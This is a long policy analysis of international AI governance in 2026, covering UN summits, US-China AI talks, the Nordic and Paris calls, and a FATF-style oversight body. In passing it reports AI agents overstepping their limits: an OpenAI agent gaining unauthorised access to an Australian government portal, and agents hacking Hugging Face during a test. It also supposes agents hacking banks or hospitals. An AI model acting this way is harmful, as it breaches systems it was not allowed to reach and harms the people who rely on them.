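The AI for Good Global Commission, a much smaller group, met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from Rwanda, Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, as well as UN agency heads and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

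The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, convened this commission with UN backing, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The General Assembly did not create it. ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched the commission on 2 July with its two co-chairs, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff. They modelled it on an older commission that promotes broadband access, and its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

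ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* presents the commission as a complement to the Panel and the Dialogue. Unlike those bodies, it includes presidents, who can change a country's policy, and chief executives, who can change a product. But it has no mandate to negotiate for governments, and the leaders named in Brookings' account do not include those of the United States or China. Its executives also have a commercial interest in wider access to AI, so the commission may agree more easily on spreading the technology than on restraining it.

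### Who went to Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, two days after the autonomous weapons conference ended in Geneva, Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. This time the subject was risk. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told journalists beforehand that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

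Gill also said that Norway and Finland would send ministers, the United States a senior diplomat, and China a group of experts. Company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the Panel would join them (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). President Emmanuel Macron of France and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sent video messages.

The two leading AI powers planned to send people well below the rank of minister, and the Chinese experts may not have been able to speak for their government. This would have been a serious obstacle at a negotiation, but it mattered less at Bridgetown because the hosts had planned no negotiated outcome.

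The UN gave two different forecasts of attendance. Gill expected some 150 participants, while Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* quotes UN advance information that put the number at over 250. Some participants joined online, and the larger figure may include them. By either forecast, the summit was far smaller than the Dialogue. Its size made a focused discussion more likely but weakened its claim to speak for the UN's members.

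The hosts alone issued the closing declaration, a political appeal with no firm promises of funding. As of late November, no evidence had emerged that the United States or China supported it.

### The proposed AI Risk Management Framework

In his summit speech, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). At the closing press conference, he asked them to "begin discussions" on it (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*), which a government could do with a single meeting.

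The framework would have six parts, according to Noroeste:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support to help every country put these into practice

Governments would also report serious incidents across borders. In his opening speech, Guterres called for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). For example, if institutes in Kenya and Norway used the same tasks and the same definition of a severe risk to test a model's ability to help hackers, a government with no institute of its own could rely on their results.

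The last item on the list is easy to underestimate. Gill cited World Bank data showing that rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Models may also behave differently across countries. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said they perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). Testing only in English could miss these problems.

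Testing in local languages is therefore a safety measure that also builds capacity, so it could appeal to both sides of the split seen in the Dialogue's consultations. The UN already supports a network of 27 AI capacity-building centres in five regions. Guterres has also proposed a global fund with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

Much of this had been proposed before. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier AI, which regulators and the Panel would develop together. It would have included shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. Guterres had also asked the July Dialogue for "common baselines for frontier systems". The Bridgetown summit mainly added a deadline, which nobody yet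 has a mandate to meet.

### Why its authors say it is not a treaty

Gill said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would give countries a structure within which to build their own safety systems. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* likewise describes the summit's aim as finding principles and methods that states could adapt to national arrangements. Guterres wants national approaches that work together, not a single model for every country. (Despite its name, it would not be a framework convention.)

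A non-binding framework has the advantages of speed and easy revision, which the United States claimed for a non-binding document on autonomous weapons. A country could also adopt the incident reports while still arguing about transparency rules.

It works less well for the oversight of advanced models. Independent evaluators need access to a model, and a developer can refuse unless some government has the legal power to require it. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly ruled out any compulsory licence. A UN framework could describe oversight without changing that, so the part most relevant to frontier AI would depend on the laws of the few countries that host the developers.

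### The American objection and the smaller states' replies

The United States objects to more than this plan. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". He added, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

The worry about bureaucracy has some basis. More than 21 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue, which was only a discussion. Diplomats at a meeting described in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* repeatedly raised the growing gap between the speeds of AI development and multilateral negotiations. The charge of centralised control is weaker, because neither the Dialogue nor the proposed framework would control anything. American officials may fear that non-binding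 texts will become binding over time, as they suggested in their complaint about "soft global governance" in July 2025.

Smaller states replied in different ways. Mottley said that countries like hers often have no say over rules that affect them. In Bridgetown she agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She would make that power a condition of buying the product. The idea is appealing because it needs no treaty. A supplier could easily refuse a customer as small as Barbados, but it would be harder to refuse a whole region that asked for the same terms.

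In the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the Dialogue's second day, the Maldives' minister argued that the real test of AI for everyone was whether a government on a small, distant island could use it safely. Rwanda's minister pointed out that African entrepreneurs struggle to expand when every market has a different rulebook. The Rwandan argument may be the best answer to Kratsios, because it presents common rules as a way to achieve his own goal of faster adoption.

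Some governments wanted much firmer rules. Eswatini's prime minister told the Dialogue that voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that could be audited and enforced across borders. Luxembourg's prime minister was ready for binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fell short. But Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Small states can speak in a universal forum, but they would have to agree with one another before they could put pressure on Washington or Beijing.

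### Legitimacy without much leverage

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where every country has a seat. Universal membership is an advantage for some tasks. Incident reporting works better with more participants, since a flaw in a widely used model may first cause harm in a country that builds no AI. Governments are also more likely to accept a common test if they helped design it.

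Limits on frontier development are harder to achieve without the two leading countries, because by the Panel's figures the other 191 UN members together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Judging by the votes on autonomous weapons, those members also cannot count on a large majority to persuade the two countries.

The General Assembly commended the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after the two superpowers had produced matching drafts, which suggests that universal membership is more useful for endorsing a text than for starting one. For AI, the UN has brought its members together before the leading powers have produced a text. That may speed up the final stage if they ever do, but it gives them little reason to start. Participants in the Brookings discussion similarly expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States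 and China cooperated on specific issues. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing efforts.

Other coalitions have moved faster with fewer members. By the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a Nordic call for control of frontier models, and Macron reported that 18 national leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security.

### What the next Dialogue and Secretary-General could take up

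The consultations around the New York Dialogue are the obvious place to begin work on the framework, because governments must already agree on priorities there. Governments could start with a common form for reporting incidents and shared definitions of severe risks, neither of which would require a company to give up a model. The Panel will have another annual report ready and also plans a brief on which governance instruments work. At a Geneva side event, the Swiss official Jorge Cancio recommended small, tangible steps of this kind before Switzerland's AI summit in June 2027.

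That order could be useful. Governments could agree on an outline in New York in May, seek companies' support for it in Geneva in June, and take a finished text to the Assembly in the autumn. Guterres's one-year deadline falls in November, soon after the opening of the Assembly session that will review the Compact. But someone would have to start drafting early in 2027, and no government appears to have offered.

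The next Secretary-General could provide a draft. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and governments had not chosen his successor when the summit met. Guterres said he would advise his successor to make AI a priority, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. At least one candidate had already called for nuclear-style rules for AI.

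A Secretary-General can convene experts and publish a text for governments to amend, but cannot require states to negotiate. The new Secretary-General could also seek donors for the capacity fund, which would give developing countries a reason to take part in work on safety. The Assembly has mandated only one more Dialogue and will have to decide whether to continue the forum. Without a renewal, the Panel's members would have time left on their three-year terms but no Dialogue at which to present their findings.

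## Talks between the United States and China

The United States sent an adviser to the first UN Dialogue on AI and planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Its direct talks with China have reached a much higher level, moving from officials in 2024 to the two presidents in 2026, but no other country has joined them.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held these talks only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

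The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about how China was using the technology. They had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their own technology policies. The Chinese delegates objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, including limits on chip exports, and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement.

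The two governments did not hold a second round of talks. The first had given neither much reason to hurry, and then Biden left office in January 2025 and President Trump escalated a trade war with China. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

Presidents Biden and Xi had more success when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States had already said the same with Britain and France, but China's agreement was new. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which covered the same question.

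The promise required little change from either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles. It also covered only the final decision, so a president could still order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack.

### The talks resume in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to announce that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

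This time trade negotiators took charge of the AI talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described this as practical, because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable relationship. It also predicted that they would steer the talks towards export controls, which the Americans had refused to negotiate in 2024.

Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

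Trump's public comments that week sounded different. On 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control.

Politicians and state media in both countries had recently dismissed warnings about AI as a trick by the other side. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. China's leadership and media called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fearmongering meant to help the United States.

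### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on the 26th.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
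| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the Chinese list of eight outcomes, in which the AI agreement is seventh.

The difference in names comes from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial". The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference probably matters only if the two terms mean different things. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a channel that covered only those would leave out most AI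 incidents to date.

More seriously, neither government defined what counts as an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent had entered a Chinese portal instead, Chinese officials might have taken it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message from Washington could have calmed them. The channel seems to be meant for such cases. It is much less clear whether the United States would have to report a dangerous model that a company had caught inside its own laboratory, or whether China would have to report a failure in a military system.

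Berkowitz (2026) also found it unclear what each side would tell the other, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had still not said by mid-November who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

Trump told reporters that under the agreement the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead was a year or more and that he did not want to open up the technology to China.

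His adviser Michael Kratsios welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). This concern helps explain why the talks have stayed so small. The Trump administration can accept talks with one rival, but it would probably see the same talks among fifty countries as the start of the global regulation it opposes.

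### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not published its own account by the following day.

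On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

Bessent was more specific in a television interview that day, but he described the agreement in different ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a person's involvement.

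These would be very different rules. The first could require someone to approve every use of an air-defence gun that shoots down missiles automatically. A government could satisfy the last even if a general ordered an invasion and machines then chose all the targets. It could also satisfy any of them by having an officer click "approve" on a list of targets too long to read. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

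VOA also reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The agreement covers much more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but it is less formal because both governments put the earlier promise in writing. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

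Three weeks before Shenzhen, the United States voted against a UN call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which gives some reason for caution. The vote is compatible with Bessent's account, since a government can favour human involvement and oppose a treaty about it, but it suggests that the administration did not want to be bound by a definition.

### The November round and the Miami summit

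In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate November round or said that the incident channel was working. Officials may have discussed AI around the summit and counted that as the promised exchange. They may also have met privately, but in September the Chinese commerce ministry had announced the first AI talks within days of the meeting.

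The two countries' armed forces were more open about their talks. A group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported both meetings. The maritime group is working from existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, but the AI negotiators do not yet have equivalent rules to review.

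Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. That meeting seems to have no published AI agenda. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any AI agreement in Miami would more likely come from the two presidents' own talks. They will also have urgent trade business, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### How quickly presidents can agree

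The talks have moved much faster because leaders took part. Bessent proposed an incident channel around 20 September, and both governments announced one within a week. Ministers did not have to persuade sceptical superiors, and no third country could object.

The presidents' approval also gives officials permission to keep talking. In May, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published remarks in which the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that diplomats had the two presidents' authorisation and that the trade teams were acting on their instructions. That permission is valuable in China, where an official who made an unauthorised concession could be taking a serious risk.

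But the presidents have used only part of their authority. Either could sign a treaty, though Trump would normally need two thirds of the Senate to approve it. A summit statement doesn't need Senate approval, but the next president can ignore it. Biden's AI dialogue with China ended in a similar way after one session.

Trump seemed to see the arrangement as personal. He told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He has about two years left in office, and his party has just lost both houses of Congress. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump now has less room to keep his promises.

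However, the new Congress may not be hostile to limits on AI. The Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development, which is far more than Trump has offered. Some Democrats might support a strong agreement with China but distrust one that Trump had made in exchange for chip sales.

A president can also change policy without Congress. In June, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security and ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Brookings. He then reversed his position on guardrails between September and November. This made an agreement more likely, but he could change his position again just as quickly.

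### Chip controls and the race for advantage

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China's government threatened countermeasures. The Treasury and the State Department had helped draft the rules, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The cabinet member responsible for the AI dialogue therefore also runs a department that helped make it harder for China to compete.

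Bessent sees no contradiction in this. He argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also argues that keeping a person involved in military operations has nothing to do with competition. He is right that a country can slow a rival and still want to avoid an accidental war with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades.

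The controls matter more if the talks turn to limits on AI itself. China wants better chips and would resist a joint limit that kept both countries in their current positions. American leaders who believe they are a year ahead also have little reason to accept one. Amodei wants both governments to agree on rules, but he also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask which aim a proposed limit was meant to serve.

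Trump has said that China should get only "older chips", and the most advanced one it can currently buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. In theory, he could allow sales of better chips in return for inspections of the data centres that used them. One difficulty is that Bessent reports few Chinese orders even for the H200, because Chinese companies are trying to build their own chips. Another is that Trump's advisers disagree about the sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is more willing to allow them than Bessent.

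China has leverage of its own, including control over much of the supply of rare earths and other critical minerals. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Chinese officials value their good relationship with Trump mainly as a way to stop further export controls. If so, China may keep attending AI talks even if they achieve nothing on AI, but it may stop if the controls keep getting tighter.

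Trade negotiators can offer China something it wants in exchange for safety measures, which the delegates in Geneva could not do. But putting them in charge also means that a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the AI talks. An incident channel should be the last thing to close in such a quarrel, so it would be safer for the two governments to run it separately from the trade talks.

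### First steps towards limits, or a way to live without them?

Some observers are hopeful. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and saw the May summit as moving AI into a more practical setting. Xiao argues that the two countries should pursue practical cooperation while they compete, so they need not trust each other first.

The present talks could plausibly lead to commitments that can be verified. Officials could agree on what counts as a serious incident and exchange reports of a few real ones. Their testing institutes could then run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. If both countries measured a dangerous ability the same way, they could set a level at which a developer must add safeguards, and eventually let each other check compliance. In September, Amodei suggested a similar sequence to the UN Security Council, starting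 with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

On a sceptical reading, both governments want to keep racing while avoiding the worst accidents. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that further meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. She was writing about the relationship as a whole, but the description also fits "joint guardrails" well.

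The sceptics have the stronger argument so far. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has accepted a restriction on its own development that the other could check. Trump's remark about brakes is also hard to reconcile with a plan for limits. Managing the rivalry is still worthwhile, because a working alert channel could prevent a war even if it never led to a treaty.

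Verifiable limits would need a stronger common interest than avoiding misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union found one in the 1960s, when both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent for AI may be keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

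An agreement to keep the most dangerous AI models out of private hands would be hard for China to carry out because it would restrict the country's policy on open models. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so anyone can download and modify them, and China offers open models to developing countries as an alternative to dependence on American companies. Leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so the United States would give up much less. Chinese negotiators would presumably want something in return, most obviously chips.

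## Coalitions of willing states: the Nordic call and the Paris Call

No third country takes part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. In the autumn of 2026 some of the countries left out began to organise without the two leading powers, much as Canada had done on landmines. Norway and Finland launched an appeal for control of frontier AI in September, and France collected signatures for another in November, this time from companies as well as governments. Neither text is binding, but some supporters hope the signatories could become a group large enough to set conditions on the sale of AI models.

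### What Norway and Finland asked for

As foreign minister in 2006, Norway's current prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, took negotiations on cluster munitions out of the CCW. He and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched their call on 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches began. That summer, AI agents had hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

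The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), would fit on one page. The signatories insist that AI remain under human direction and control, and they make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
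- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

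The third request, the most ambitious, takes up the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul in 2024 but never delivered. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

But the signatories only asked UN members to explore the idea. They did not create an agency, specify any thresholds or set up a compulsory testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also addressed their first request, for mandatory testing, to companies. Only a government can make testing mandatory, yet the leaders did not promise to pass such a law at home.

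The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. One of the 22 was Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa and Türkiye also signed, although neither had endorsed the much vaguer New Delhi declaration. By the Bridgetown summit in late November, the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were all absent at the launch. (Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU's member countries, so France still had to decide for itself.)

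The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Other critics thought the call was too timid. Aguirre, head of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to license AI developers immediately and make executives criminally liable for serious harm. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years. He argued that the EU and the United States could already restrain the leading companies by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking (Cash, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

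Spielkamp is right about the delay, and the EU could enforce its own law while it negotiated. His approach would help Kenya or Moldova much less, because they would have to hope that European and American prosecutors acted on their behalf.

### From Évian to Paris

The French initiative grew out of the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The week before, Trump had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models, and the company had switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. European leaders came hoping the United States would treat them as trusted partners, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that President Macron welcomed the United States' recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response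 "strictly nationalist".

Macron continued these discussions on 9 November with about fifty people in Paris and online. According to the Élysée's list, reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain took part, along with the US Treasury secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, and executives from seven companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the researchers who attended.

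The meeting ended with the signing of a declaration. The Canadian government's English name for it is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Nordic call, so at first the Paris Call expanded the coalition mainly by adding companies.

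Ten companies signed, but Google and Meta did not. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists the ten as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and campaign organisations, including LawZero and SaferAI, also signed.

Macron exaggerated when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary attended, and Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were not among the first six. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an early supporter, but the Canadian prime minister's office did not list it. By the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, 18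 national leaders had signed, according to Macron.

### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

| Subject | Promise | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Develop a common framework for testing models and managing risks, and publish results that are not sensitive | Governments, developers and researchers, drawing on the network of safety institutes |
| Alerts | Strengthen early warnings and incident reports, and study a new mechanism for cooperation | Signatories in general |
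| Whistleblowers | Open secure channels for reporting systemic risks | Governments |
| Shutdown | Set up ways to interrupt a model | Developers |
| Liability | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Policymakers |

None of these promises has a known deadline or penalty, and the Élysée's communiqué gave neither, according to Libnanews (2026). Even the company pledge made in Seoul had a due date. Only the promise on evaluation is tied to an existing body, the network of safety institutes, which has no power over companies.

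The evaluation plan is still useful. Testers would focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They would publish results in a standard format in a public repository, so a ministry choosing between two models could compare them. Someone would have to decide which results were too sensitive to publish, and a company might prefer to withhold more than necessary.

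A shutdown mechanism works best when a model runs on its developer's own computers. It cannot shut down copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and two signatories, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, have released open models. The available accounts mention no government right to order a shutdown, so the decision would presumably stay with the company.

The policymakers hope for liability rules that protect victims and give companies legal certainty, but these aims can conflict. If an American company's AI agent disabled a Norwegian hospital, a fixed limit on damages would make the company's costs predictable but might leave the hospital to pay for most of the damage. The signatories have not said which country's courts would hear such a case.

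Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The record of the Seoul pledge mostly supports him.

### Selling only to developers that pass

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October 2026 commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a way to put more pressure on developers. Middle powers would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. Possible members include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU countries. LaForge and Orr also wanted these governments to share testing facilities and agree on red lines for frontier AI in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

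The governments could do this without a treaty by agreeing on a set of tests and each writing them into its own law. If they also accepted one another's results, a developer would have to pass only once to sell in every member country, and one that refused would lose its customers in all of them. Governments already regulate cars and medicines in broadly this way, and a manufacturer's home country has no veto over the rules.

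Aguirre also wants governments to shut unsafe companies out of their markets, but he asks every country to act immediately instead of waiting for a coalition. That would be quicker for the EU, which has a large market and already has an AI law, but a developer could more easily abandon a small country that acted alone.

The main weakness of the idea is that a rule about sales applies only when a company tries to sell a model in the coalition's countries. A company could train a dangerous model, use it in its own laboratory or supply it to the American armed forces, and never offer it to anyone in the coalition. Governments could partly solve this by attaching the condition to the developer rather than to each model. OpenAI, for instance, would have to let auditors examine how it handled its unreleased models before it could sell any model in Germany. That would be a much bigger demand than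 a product test, and companies would resist it more.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works without a treaty

In December 2026 Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 created the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China, and no treaty behind it, yet governments around the world have rewritten their banking laws to satisfy it. It works roughly like this:

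1. The members agree on standards, which currently consist of forty recommendations. Regional partner bodies bring the total number of countries and territories committed to them to more than 200.
2. Experts from other countries visit each one and judge whether it has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice.
3. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to fix them.
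4. If it makes too little progress, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees on an action plan with its government.
5. Banks and investors become more cautious about the country. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.
6. The worst cases go on a "black list", and the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures under their own laws.
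7. A country that completes its plan leaves the grey list after another visit.

Asianet Newsable's *FATF Plenary in Mexico City Declares War on Global Fraud Epidemic* describes several of these steps at one meeting in February 2026. Delegates approved evaluations of Austria, Italy and Singapore, reviewed reforms in 21 countries, and added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the grey list.

Some of the Nordic call's first signatories have themselves been on the grey list: Iceland, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

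*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager and several colleagues, had already described how something similar might work for AI. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, based on how well each country supervised its AI developers. Members could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Each government would keep its own regulator, and the organisation would check whether that regulator did its job.

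This has an advantage over testing models one at a time because it would cover what happens inside a laboratory before any sale. It would also let countries begin before agreeing on a treaty.

But the FATF model has known faults. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) notes that countries apply the FATF's standards with varying effectiveness, which lets criminals look for the weakest jurisdiction. AI developers might do the same. A more basic difficulty is that the FATF has included the largest financial powers from the start, and banks take its lists seriously partly because they need access to dollars and fear American regulators. An AI body founded by the Nordic call's signatories would have to begin by evaluating the United States and China from outside, probably without their cooperation. Listing the United States would also be much harder than listing a country like Papua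 New Guinea.

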